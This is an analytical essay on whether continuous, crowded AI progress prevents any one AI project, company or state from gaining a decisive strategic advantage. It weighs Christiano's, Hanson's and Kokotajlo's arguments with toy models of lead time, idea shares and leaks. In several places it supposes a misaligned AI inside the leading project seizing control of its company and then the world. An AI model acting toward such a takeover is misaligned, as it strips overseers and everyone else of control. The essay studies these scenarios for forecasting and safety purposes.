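# How much continuity the crowded-world argument against AI takeover requires

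## The argument from many AIs and the three quantities it turns on

The crowded-world argument is a reply to an old worry that a single AI system, or whoever runs it, will become so much stronger than everyone else that it can take control of the world. According to the argument, AI ability grows continuously, in small steps that many groups take at about the same time. The most capable system, the leader, will therefore always have others almost as able around it, which will stop it from seizing power.

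The dispute goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another. Yudkowsky expected one machine intelligence to outgrow the world's ability to control it, most likely by improving itself. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives these views newer names, using "AI monotheism" for a future with one AI in charge of everything and "AI polytheism" for a future with many AIs of roughly equal power, in balance for a long period if not for good. Until recently, according to the essay, most discussion of AI assumed a single AI.

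### The premises

The fullest short statement of the argument comes from an opponent. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased a view he had heard several times and then argued against it. With the unstated parts filled in, it runs:

1. AI progress is continuous. No project suddenly produces a system far better than past progress would lead one to expect.
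2. Many projects take part, and what one of them discovers reaches the others through trade and theft.
3. So at any given time the leader has near-peers, rivals close enough in ability to contest what it does.
4. Near-peers acting together are stronger than the leader.
5. They can notice a bid for power and act against it while it is still reversible.
6. They would choose to do so.
7. So no single AI can take over.

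The main difficulty is the step from premise 1, "progress is continuous", to premise 3, "rivals are close enough to matter". Premise 1 compares today's best system with last year's best systems, while premise 3 compares the leader's system with other people's systems on the same day. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects continuity because someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing. That may well be right, but the slightly worse version could be the leader's own previous model. Progress would then be continuous even if no rival were close to the leader. The argument therefore also needs premise 2, which is an empirical claim about how fast ideas, people and stolen files move between projects.

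Supporters do not always keep the two claims separate. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Matthew Barnett (2019) defines a continuous takeoff as development roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. ("Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one.) He then restates the definition to mean that no project ever leaps far ahead of all earlier projects, and infers that no individual system will have more power than all the earlier projects combined. But that combined power can restrain anyone only if the earlier systems are controlled by others, still running, and able to act together.

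The conclusion also needs a definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of much of this debate, wrote of a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this ability may never use it. As Kokotajlo points out in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, it could be too cautious or too ethical to try, or could try and fail through bad luck. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

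The leader may be a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended), a company, or a state, and a lead that would suffice for one may be useless to another. Christiano, whom people often cite for the crowded-world view, has agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but he denies this for smaller bodies such as corporations. Kokotajlo, who quotes him in the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, replies that he imagined a company gaining control of the United States government, not fighting it, and that the company's own AIs would probably have gained control of the company first.

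### Continuous, slow and crowded

Discussions of this argument tend to group together three properties of AI progress, which makes the argument sound better than it is. Progress is continuous if it has no jumps, slow if each doubling of ability takes a long time, and crowded if many projects are close to the most advanced one.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would have predicted. It measures the size of a jump by the years of ordinary progress the advance replaced, so an invention that immediately delivers ten years of expected progress is a ten-year discontinuity. Whether a development looks continuous can depend on how much history we use to set the trend. Barnett concedes in *Distinguishing definitions of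 takeoff* (2020) that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so anyone extrapolating from the 1700s would have been badly wrong about the 1800s.

A curve can be smooth under this definition and still be steep. Barnett's example is generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 nearly photorealistic ones, though each paper in between made only minor improvements and used more computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Tom Davidson, the researcher named in the title, forecast about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all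 of them, and clearly superhuman systems within a further year. A smooth curve can be even steeper. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a single hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, is enough for a fast takeoff without any break in the curve.

The term "slow takeoff", which people used to apply to the Davidson sort of scenario, has made this harder to see. AI Impacts compares two meanings of the phrase. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff requires only that world output double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A world economy that doubles in four years and shortly afterwards in one is "slow" by that test, though few people living through it would call it slow. *“Slow” takeoff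 is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues, with weak confidence, that a smooth takeoff will on average be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one.

Crowding varies independently of both. Hanson thought AI could make the world economy double within months and still expected no project to outstrip the rest, as Barnett stresses in his survey of the definitions. Progress can also be slow and continuous and still leave a wide gap in power. By Barnett's account, the rifle improved a little each decade, with no surprising leap, yet the nations rich enough to manufacture it held a large advantage over those that were not. A jump could also leave nobody ahead, if a laboratory published its breakthrough the day it was made and everyone copied it within the week.

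A defender of the crowded-world argument therefore needs to establish more than the shape of the curve. Whether premises 3, 4 and 5 hold depends on three quantities: how much more ability the lead gives the leader, how much of the world's thinking the leader does, and how long the leader needs to act compared with the time its rivals need to respond.

### What a lead is worth

The lead time, L, is how long a rival needs to reach the ability the leader has now, in calendar time. The doubling time, T, is how long some stated measure of capability takes to double. Suppose the leader's capability grows steadily, so that after a time t it equals its starting value multiplied by 2^(t/T), and suppose a rival follows the same path L months behind. The rival then stands today where the leader stood L months ago. Dividing one level by the other gives the capability ratio:

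leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/T)

The exponent is the number of times capability doubles during the lead. If a leader is four months ahead and capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable, and if capability doubles every month, 16 times. Progress is equally continuous in all three cases, and the lead in months is the same. Whether the rival counts as a near-peer depends on the lead L divided by the doubling time T, and continuity doesn't determine either one.

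If growth is steadily exponential and the lead time doesn't change, the ratio stays constant. In Forethought's example, if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output remains eight times as large. Under superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself rises, there is no fixed T to put into the formula, but we can still count how many doublings the leader has made in the last L months. That number rises as doublings get shorter. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one entered three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. Similarly, one project's lead over another can stay constant in time while growing in ability.

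The measure has to be named each time because different measures of the same systems double at different rates, so the same lead gives different ratios.

### From capability to power

The ratio between two systems on a capability measure does not establish the ratio of their power, which is easy to forget when a benchmark shows one system far above the other. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. Christiano observed that the team would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gain would bring the team to the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, and the world produces several times that. The participant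 he was answering had fairly pointed out that a project may not need half of the world economy if a much smaller part, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, is enough to decide the outcome.

Kokotajlo describes the relative power of states at war with Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. A difference of 400 points means that the stronger side wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and that an alliance can have its own rating. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a capability ratio lacks a rule for converting "twice as good at a task" into a chance of winning a conflict. Nobody has such a rule for AI.

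The cognitive labor share is the leader's part of all the thinking work done in the world, by people and machines together, adjusted for quality. It is a partial guide to premise 4, because a coalition combines its members' strength and the capability ratio compares the leader with only one rival at a time. As a rough illustration, if there are five equal rivals, human work is left out, and ability simply adds up, then a leader 1.26 times as capable as each rival does 20% of the total. A leader 2 times as capable does 29%, and one 16 times as capable does 76%. Real shares also depend on how many copies of its system each project can run, so a better model on fewer chips may do less of the world's thinking than a worse model on many.

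Adding up the rivals assumes that they pool what they have. Kokotajlo reports a common objection to his view, that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to take over the world. He answers that each project works with the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the leader can have access to more ideas than any other project even if the others together discover more than it does. Premise 4 is more plausible if the rivals share their secrets, but he expects coalitions for that purpose to be hard to form.

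The last comparison is between action time and response time. Action time, D, runs from the leader's first hostile step until rivals can no longer reverse the outcome. Response time, R, is how long rivals need to detect the step, identify who took it, decide what to do and act effectively. Premise 5 requires R to be shorter than D. Neither can be read from a capability curve. A leader only slightly ahead might succeed if its rivals take longer to agree on a response than it needs to act, and a leader 16 times as capable as its rivals might fail if its plan requires two years of building factories. Rivals can also catch up while a long plan is under way. If the leader is four months ahead, its plan takes a year and its rivals keep progressing, then for the last eight months it faces rivals at least as capable as it was on the day it began.

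The argument also assumes that rivals are willing to resist (premise 6). Commenters on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* objected that if the usual way of building AI leaves most systems misaligned, people cannot count on them to shut down a defector, and they may even join it.

### Five positions

People who have thought about these quantities disagree on which of them matters most. Their positions come down to five.

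- Rivals would check a leader, because systems nearly as good will already be in use all over the world when the best one arrives.
- A lead of months can be enough, because when progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, 0.3 to 3 years do the work of 30.
- Accelerating growth widens a lead, so that whoever starts ahead pulls further away unless its technology spreads to the others.
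- Feedback decides, and a head start counts for little unless the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research.
- The size of the lead matters little, because other things settle whether a takeover succeeds.

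## The case that rivals would check a leader

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version of this view, and Robin Hanson gave an earlier one. Both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they doubt that one group will have it while everyone else has nothing comparable.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* has two premises. The first, which is why he expects continuity, is that if many people are trying to build something, someone will make a slightly worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

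If both premises hold at every step, AI develops through a long series of systems, each a little better than the last and each put to work as soon as it exists because it is worth money. The most capable system then arrives in a world where companies and armies already use its predecessors. Christiano thought that even a fairly crude general AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018, but the world will have changed by the time such an AI arrives.

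Christiano considers the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. A chimpanzee's brain is only about three times smaller than ours, yet chimpanzees make almost no technology, so perhaps a modest improvement can sometimes open an enormous gap. If a slightly worse AI compares to the better one as a chimpanzee does to a human, nobody will have much use for it, and it won't help anyone resist the better one. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology, while developers will select every AI for usefulness. This is a good reply for abilities that customers pay for, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody is trying to sell, which may include skill at seizing power.

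The first premise also assumes that many people are trying, and whether that is true depends on how broadly we describe their goal. Many people were working on flight at the time of the Wright brothers if we count balloons and airships, but far fewer were working on heavier-than-air machines. Some ideas, like wheels on suitcases, also go unused for years although anyone could have had them. But this is rare where the possible profits are very large, as they now are in AI.

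Hanson relies more on the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a bigger one now and then. He adds that no academic field's progress looks "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large advances, when measured by citations. If AI is similar, a project could get far ahead only by finding many improvements that everyone else had missed.

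Hanson had defended a related view in 2008 against Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky argued that past growth is a poor guide to self-improving AI, because people have so far improved their tools and methods but never redesigned their brains. Hanson's reply appears beside that essay in the 2013 e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He held that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each raised the growth rate by a similar amount. Farming probably began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Industry, he guessed, needed networks of specialists that only a large economy could support. One group could hardly have kept either development to itself.

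Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky had a theory of how fast growth would be but had not said what it implied for "transition inequality", or how unevenly the gains would fall. The complaint was fair, since fast growth alone does not put one project ahead. But Hanson's history shows only that many people contributed to farming and industry, and some of them could still have become far more powerful than others.

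Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones. Those judgements look worse now, but his point about small innovations doesn't depend on them.

### What the output test measures

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expects the same pattern at slower growth rates, with output doubling over eight years before it doubles over two. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

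Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, which would double it in about 23 years. Christiano pictured growth reaching something like 50% a year, and then 100% some years later.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what this requires in a simple case. Suppose AI can replace people in any kind of work, so that world output is human output H plus AI output A, and suppose A multiplies by g every year while H stays about the same. The first one-year doubling then begins when

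gA + H = 2(A + H), which gives A = H ÷ (g − 2).

If AI output triples each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, so total output is then twice human output. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much as people, so the total has grown 1.98-fold. A little growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling, so takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. The total has then grown only 1.5-fold in the previous four years, so takeoff is fast. In this model, whether takeoff is slow or fast therefore depends on whether AI output grows by less or more than a factor of three a year.

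The calculation does not depend on how many projects there are, so A could be the output of ten companies or of one. Nor can we infer from the growth of world output how large an advantage a lead gives. In the case that just passes, world output grows on average by a factor of 1.19 a year while AI output triples. If a rival follows the leader's path a year behind, the leader's capability, measured by AI output, is three times the rival's, a much larger gap than one would expect from the economic statistics.

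Large differences in ability can also have little effect on world output. Suppose a technology makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. A basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55. If a second technology, a thousand times more effective, makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over $50.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still help rivals. To double the world economy, AI would have to do an enormous amount of work for people outside the company that built it. Governments, banks and armies would therefore have several years to get used to powerful AI and build defences with it, although they might be renting all of it from the leader.

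### Why hoarding should lose to trading

A leader might try to widen its lead by keeping its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo proposed this in 2019, in an argument that he later partly corrected, and Christiano answered him with an economic argument:

1. AI progress depends largely on things that money buys, such as computing power, energy, data and other people's software.
2. A project that lets others use its technology gets paid for it, and can spend the money on developing more.
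3. A project that hoards its technology gives up this revenue. It can afford less computing power than a similar project that sells, and eventually it has less technology as well.
4. So selling makes a project grow faster, at least until it is a large fraction of the world economy.
5. A hoarder could avoid this problem if it already had more computing power than everyone else combined. But then it would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and we would be talking about a coalition of states.

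To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a company makes up 1% of the world economy, and trade benefits the company and the rest of the world by equal amounts. If each side gains an amount equal to the company's present size, the company doubles in size while the rest of the world grows by about 1%. Once the company is half of the economy, equal gains make both sides grow at the same rate. Trade therefore helps a small project catch up with the rest of the world but does not let it pull ahead, unless it belongs to a bloc big enough to do most of its trading internally.

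AI projects start out small compared with the world economy. A project that spends $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of a $100 trillion economy and would have to double nearly 17 times to match it. A project that spends $100 billion a year would still have to double ten times. Christiano finds it implausible that a project could grow that much before investors noticed how valuable its technology was. If a small project were about to take over the world, the market would have to be undervaluing it enormously.

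Kokotajlo had imagined a coalition of rivals as an alliance for sharing secrets. Given this argument, Christiano expected it to look much like the ordinary world economy, whose members already buy technology from one another. Kokotajlo objected that the leader could use that technology too, by buying or stealing it, and that a single company can keep secrets from the world more easily than the world can keep secrets from the company. Christiano agreed that the leader could buy technology but pointed out that it would have to sell something to pay for it.

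### Secrets, investors and taxes

One participant in the exchange pointed out that a company can sell the use of its technology while keeping the technology secret. Google does this with its search algorithms, and AI companies similarly rent out their models over the internet while keeping the trained parameters private. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it leaves Christiano's economics intact but removes much of the protection against a takeover. Customers have powerful AI only as long as the leader chooses to serve them, and if the leader is a misaligned AI, they may be depending on copies of the system they would need to resist.

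Christiano answered that such a leader is like any other company that charges for private technology. If its technology were so good that nobody could compete, it could take over the world by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a company growing that powerful would attract attention, and a government would nationalize or tax it, or competitors would copy it. His objection also describes how others might check the leader, though nationalization would only transfer the lead from the company to a state.

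Kokotajlo's other reply was that a project can run on investors' money. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was losing about a billion dollars a year in 2019 and had never made a profit. A leader might need to hoard for only a few years, so it would not matter that hoarding fails in the long run.

A made-up example shows how long secret methods could keep a hoarder ahead. Two projects start with equal computing power, but the hoarder's methods make its chips 1.5 times as productive. The seller's computing power doubles each year, while the hoarder's grows by 40%. The hoarder is still about 5% ahead after one year, but about 27% behind after two. Whether a year is enough depends on how long decisive action takes.

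Rapid economic growth would make hoarding harder to finance. If the world economy doubled every year, an investor whose wealth stayed the same would have an eighth of their original share after three years. Investors who could afford the leading project at first would eventually be unable to fund it. Kokotajlo accepted that under these conditions a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. He then asked what would happen if AI sped up AI research before it sped up the rest of the economy. In that case, investors would not fall behind, and much of the pressure to sell would disappear.

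In either case, a government can get around the problem by letting everyone else trade, taxing the growing economy, and giving the money to a project that publishes nothing. The project's funding then grows with the economy, and it can use all the public discoveries as well as its own.

### When the leader is a state

Christiano's concession about major powers shows that his argument did not cover this case. He added that the time needed to pull far enough ahead to win a war would tend to shrink as economic and technological progress sped up.

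Suppose, for illustration, that a country needs to gain the equivalent of two doublings of world output on its rivals. At today's growth rate, two doublings take about 47 years, which gives rivals time to copy its technology, form alliances and change governments. Two doublings take eight years if output doubles every four years, and two years if it doubles every year. With faster growth, the country still has to keep its discoveries from spreading, but for a much shorter time.

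So Christiano's position is more reassuring about a company, or an AI with only a company's resources, than about a superpower or a company that gains a superpower's backing.

### Growth has not sped up first

In one later discussion, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 70%, and Kokotajlo put it at 30%. By 2025, critics were arguing that a takeoff in the late 2020s would be fast by Christiano's own test, because AI had not yet visibly affected world output. Some people replied that takeoff had already begun, since AI was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. But Christiano had predicted a world that AI had already transformed, which is a much larger change than a productivity gain in two professions.

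The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030. To pass the test in the four years just before that, world output would have to double, growing by an average of 19% a year from January 2026. After one ordinary year of 3% growth, the remaining three would have to average 25%. After two ordinary years, the last two would have to average 37%, and after three, output would have to grow by 83% in the last year.

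In a 2023 post in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano suggested using AI revenue to get evidence earlier. He predicted that on the slow view, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the fast view, they might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, and he treated each of the six factors of ten in that range as equally likely. He guessed that AI revenue was already about $1 billion a year. Reaching that level without explosive growth ruled out two of the six, so the evidence favoured slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion without explosive growth would rule out four and raise the factor to 3.

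A critic in the same thread objected that people can believe in fast takeoff without holding any particular view about the revenue of today's AI, which he did not regard as an early form of general AI. He thought today's AI could become as important as the internet and then level off. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect existing systems to stop short of transforming the world, and asked why they should stop at $1 trillion rather than $10 trillion. The critic made a stronger point about the early figures, arguing that almost everyone could have foreseen a billion-dollar industry, so reaching that level is little evidence about whether AI will produce a hundred trillion dollars.

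AI revenue has since passed an annual rate of $100 billion, which fits Christiano's forecast of steady growth but also makes a late date more important to his case. If AI now produces $100 billion a year against everyone else's $100 trillion, and its output triples each year (the fastest growth that passes the test in the simple model), it would match human output in a little over six years. The first one-year doubling would then come around 2033. If AI output grows much faster, takeoff fails the test. Revenue probably understates AI's output, and starting from $1 trillion would make the date about two years earlier.

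Christiano could give up the output test and still be right that AI improves in small steps. But if the economy does not speed up before AI becomes overwhelming, armies and governments will have had little time to adopt the earlier systems, and investors will still be rich enough to fund a hoarder. The leader's near-peers would then be a handful of other AI projects, and its main worry would be how many months behind they were.

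## The case that a lead of months can be enough

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of a few months could be enough to take over the world. For the sake of argument, he accepted his opponents' view that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", as he had heard Christiano put it. Even then, he put the chance at 30% or more that one AI project, or one AI, would at some point be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

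He worried less about human conquerors than about a misaligned AI inside the leading project taking over. A project whose AI was aligned might choose not to take over, and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

### The original argument

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which gives an improved version of the argument and then explains what is wrong with it. The improved version runs roughly as follows, with his later verdict after each step:

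1. For much of history, a 30-year technological lead was not enough to dominate the world, but since the Industrial Revolution it has been. (Still held.)
2. When progress speeds up, the lead a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, 0.3 to 3 years will do. (Still held.)
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and AI could easily have one. (Still held.)
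4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that takeoff lasts. (Given up.)
5. So there is a reasonable chance that someone gains a decisive strategic advantage. (No longer follows.)

"Still held" is a modest claim, because Kokotajlo says he has thought about these points for a while without finding a convincing counterargument but has not investigated them in detail.

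Step 1 rests on comparisons such as Kokotajlo's guess that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. These comparisons are between states, which already have armies and factories for new technology to improve. A company 30 years ahead in AI research has neither, so the 30-year figure applies to it only if it can get hold of a state's resources, as Kokotajlo thinks it might.

Step 2 divides thirty years by the speedup. A speedup of 10 gives three years, and a speedup of 100 gives 0.3 years, or a little under four months. He calls this a plausible conjecture, and it assumes that everything a conqueror has to do speeds up by the same factor. If AI makes weapons design 100 times faster but factory building only three times faster, a lead of 0.3 years may be long enough to design excellent weapons but too short to build any.

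For step 3, Kokotajlo pictured the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff. They receive huge investments or become state projects, keep using public research, and stop publishing their own. The leader starts a year ahead of the second-best project. Spying, leaks and sales then cut its lead to six months, which he wrote would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own conversion, however, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore meets the 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and 60 is in the upper half of the range he took from Christiano.

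Kokotajlo defended step 4 by listing what might lengthen or shorten a lead. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, may get more data from its users, and can lobby for regulations that hinder newcomers. Spies, leaks, and the lost revenue on which Christiano based his objection might shorten the lead. Kokotajlo judged that the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

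Many commenters on the 2019 post attacked step 4. According to Kokotajlo, none of them found the actual mistake, which he noticed himself a few months later.

He had supported the step with a toy model of projects that draw on public ideas plus their own secrets, in which the project with the most secrets keeps pulling ahead. That is correct if we count ideas. But steps 2 to 4 are about years, and the two are related by

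lead in years = ideas the rival still lacks ÷ ideas the rival gains per year.

If a rival lacks 300 of the leader's ideas and gains 100 a year, it is three years behind. If everyone then starts making progress ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas put it only 0.3 years behind. The lead in time shrinks by nine-tenths even though none of the leader's secrets have leaked.

His analogy of two cars on a ramp, where the gap stays fixed in seconds but grows in distance, fits a world in which no project shares anything. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, those ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

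Suppose the leader starts with 200 ideas and its rival with 100, and the leader's total doubles every year. As in Kokotajlo's model, a project with more ideas discovers more. In the first version of this example, both projects keep all their ideas secret, and each discovers as many ideas during a year as it had at the start. In the second version, each discovers only a tenth as many, and the leader gets the rest of its new ideas from publications that the rival also reads. In the first year of this second version, the leader finds 20 ideas and reads 180, which brings it to 400. The rival finds 10, reads the same 180, and reaches 290.

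| Year | Leader's ideas | Rival's ideas, all hoarding | Leader's lead | Rival's ideas, 90% public | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 ideas, 12 months | 100 | 100 ideas, 6.3 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 ideas, 12 months | 290 | 110 ideas, 3.4 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 ideas, 12 months | 679 | 121 ideas, 1.8 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 ideas, 12 months | 1,467 | 133 ideas, 1.0 month |

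(The months assume that ideas arrive evenly through each year. The second lead starts at about six months because the public ideas are already helping the rival catch up.)

The leader begins with twice as many ideas as its rival and a six-month lead. After three years of mostly public progress, the gap in ideas has grown by a third, but the leader now has just 9% more ideas than its rival and its lead in time has fallen to one month.

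Kokotajlo concluded that for a project responsible for only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. In the comments on his review, he said that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. The more widely AI progress is distributed, the more strongly acceleration works against a decisive advantage.

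He was not entirely comfortable with this. He sees many rapid takeovers and sudden shifts in the balance of power in history, and he said he was confused about how to reconcile them with his model.

### How large a share of the research

The correction is much weaker if the leader makes a large part of the progress itself. To see how much weaker, take the case most favourable to the leader, in which it keeps all its discoveries secret and everyone else publishes theirs. Let s be the leader's share of all discoveries, and let the total number of ideas double every T months. In the long run, a rival has everything except the leader's share, so

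leader's ideas ÷ rival's ideas = 1 ÷ (1 − s),

and the rival needs L = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)) to reach the leader's present level.

A leader that makes 10% of all discoveries ends up with 1.11 times as many ideas as its rivals. One that makes 30% has 1.43 times as many, and one that makes half has twice as many. If the leader's share stays the same, so does this ratio, but its lead in time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. With a 30% share and ideas doubling every 12 months, the leader is about six months ahead. If ideas start doubling ten times as fast, the lead falls to less than three weeks. To stay six months ahead, the leader would have to raise its share to about 97%.

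The original conclusion could still hold, according to the review. Kokotajlo says that even in a takeoff lasting several years, progress could be unevenly distributed, with perhaps 30% of the strategically relevant research happening inside a single corporation. He thinks a share of this size at the start of such a takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

He doesn't say how he arrived at 30%. It is far less than the majority his critics said a project would need, but far more than a company gets just by having the best model on the market. Much also depends on the meaning of "strategically relevant." A company might do 30% of the world's research on training AI systems but almost none of the world's research on missiles or computer security, and it isn't obvious which of these should count.

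### Whether power follows ideas or time

In a comment on the review, Davidson asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. That dependence could have rescued the 2019 argument, because the lead in ideas keeps growing even when the lead in time shrinks.

Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He said he had assumed that power comes from a lead in time, but also that the lead needed gets shorter as progress speeds up. He suspected that a better model would tie power directly to ideas. He thought the model would be supported if the lead a conqueror needs, in years, had shrunk in proportion as the number of ideas the world produces each year rose, but he had no data on this.

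His two assumptions already come close to measuring a lead in ideas. Suppose the world produced ten ideas a year in the industrial era, so a 30-year lead was 300 ideas. At ten times that pace, 300 ideas take three years, and at 100 times they take 0.3 years. The figure of 0.3 to 3 years therefore follows if a lead of 300 ideas is decisive at any speed.

Suppose a project is three years ahead when the takeoff begins, and progress until then has run at the industrial-era pace. The project has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, but it needs 300. At ten times the earlier pace, those 30 ideas give it a lead of 0.3 years, but it needs three years. Either way it has a tenth of the lead it needs, so measuring the lead in ideas doesn't fix the argument.

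If a fixed number of ideas is decisive, though, Kokotajlo's 30% estimate looks reasonable. At 30 times the industrial pace, the world produces 300 ideas a year. A leader that makes and keeps secret 30% of them adds 90 a year to its lead, which grows from 30 ideas to 300 in three years. At 100 times the pace this takes about 11 months, but at ten times it takes nine years, and the takeoff is probably over by then. This assumes that the nearest rival has no secrets. If the rival makes and hides 20% of the world's discoveries, the lead grows by only 30 ideas a year at 30 times the pace, and reaching 300 takes nine years.

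But a fixed number is implausible, because 300 secrets should matter much more when the world knows 1,000 things than when it knows 100,000. Power seems more likely to depend on the ratio of the leader's knowledge to its rivals'. On that view, the relevant comparison is the ratio that a 30-year lead used to provide. If knowledge grew at 3% a year, roughly as the world economy does now, 30 years multiplied it by 2.4, and a leader would need 59% of all discoveries to get the same ratio over its rivals. If it grew at half that rate, 36% would be enough. Kokotajlo's 30% then looks somewhat low, although a leader whose share rose during the takeoff could start there and end up with enough.

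Both ways of counting ignore the possibility that one idea matters far more than the others. Another participant in the discussion distinguished a broad advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Because different projects work on different things, and progress on each may come in bursts, a project that was behind in most respects could briefly have a tall advantage. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, the bursts might average out into smooth, evenly distributed progress. He wasn't sure they would, and thought the question was worth modelling.

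### Whether leaks speed up with research

The argument so far assumes that the leader's secrets don't leak. Kokotajlo didn't expect this in 2019, but he thought leaks and successful spying would become only a little more common while research became 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that human nature would be the same, and that people would still work in companies and governments and use more or less the same internet. New AI tools might make spying easier or harder, and he said he was not particularly confident about this.

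Suppose that the leader makes 30% of all discoveries and that each one leaks after two years. At the industrial pace of ten ideas a year, the leader has six secrets at any given time. At ten times that pace it has 60, and at 100 times it has 600. If 300 secrets are decisive, the leader reaches that number when progress is 50 times as fast. But if leaks speed up as much as research does, a secret lasts only about a week at 100 times the pace, and the leader never has more than six. Acceleration therefore helps the leader only to the extent that leaks speed up less than research does. Even if secrets still last two years, the leader needs that long to accumulate 600, so a takeoff that ended within a year would leave it with only half as many.

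Kokotajlo's historical evidence is mixed. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He attributes this to the difficulty of keeping secrets across a whole economy for decades, and expects a single company to find it much easier for a few years. In his other example, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own. If rivals in a takeoff ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution also needed four years, the leader's advantage would be equivalent to a 40-year lead during the Industrial Revolution.

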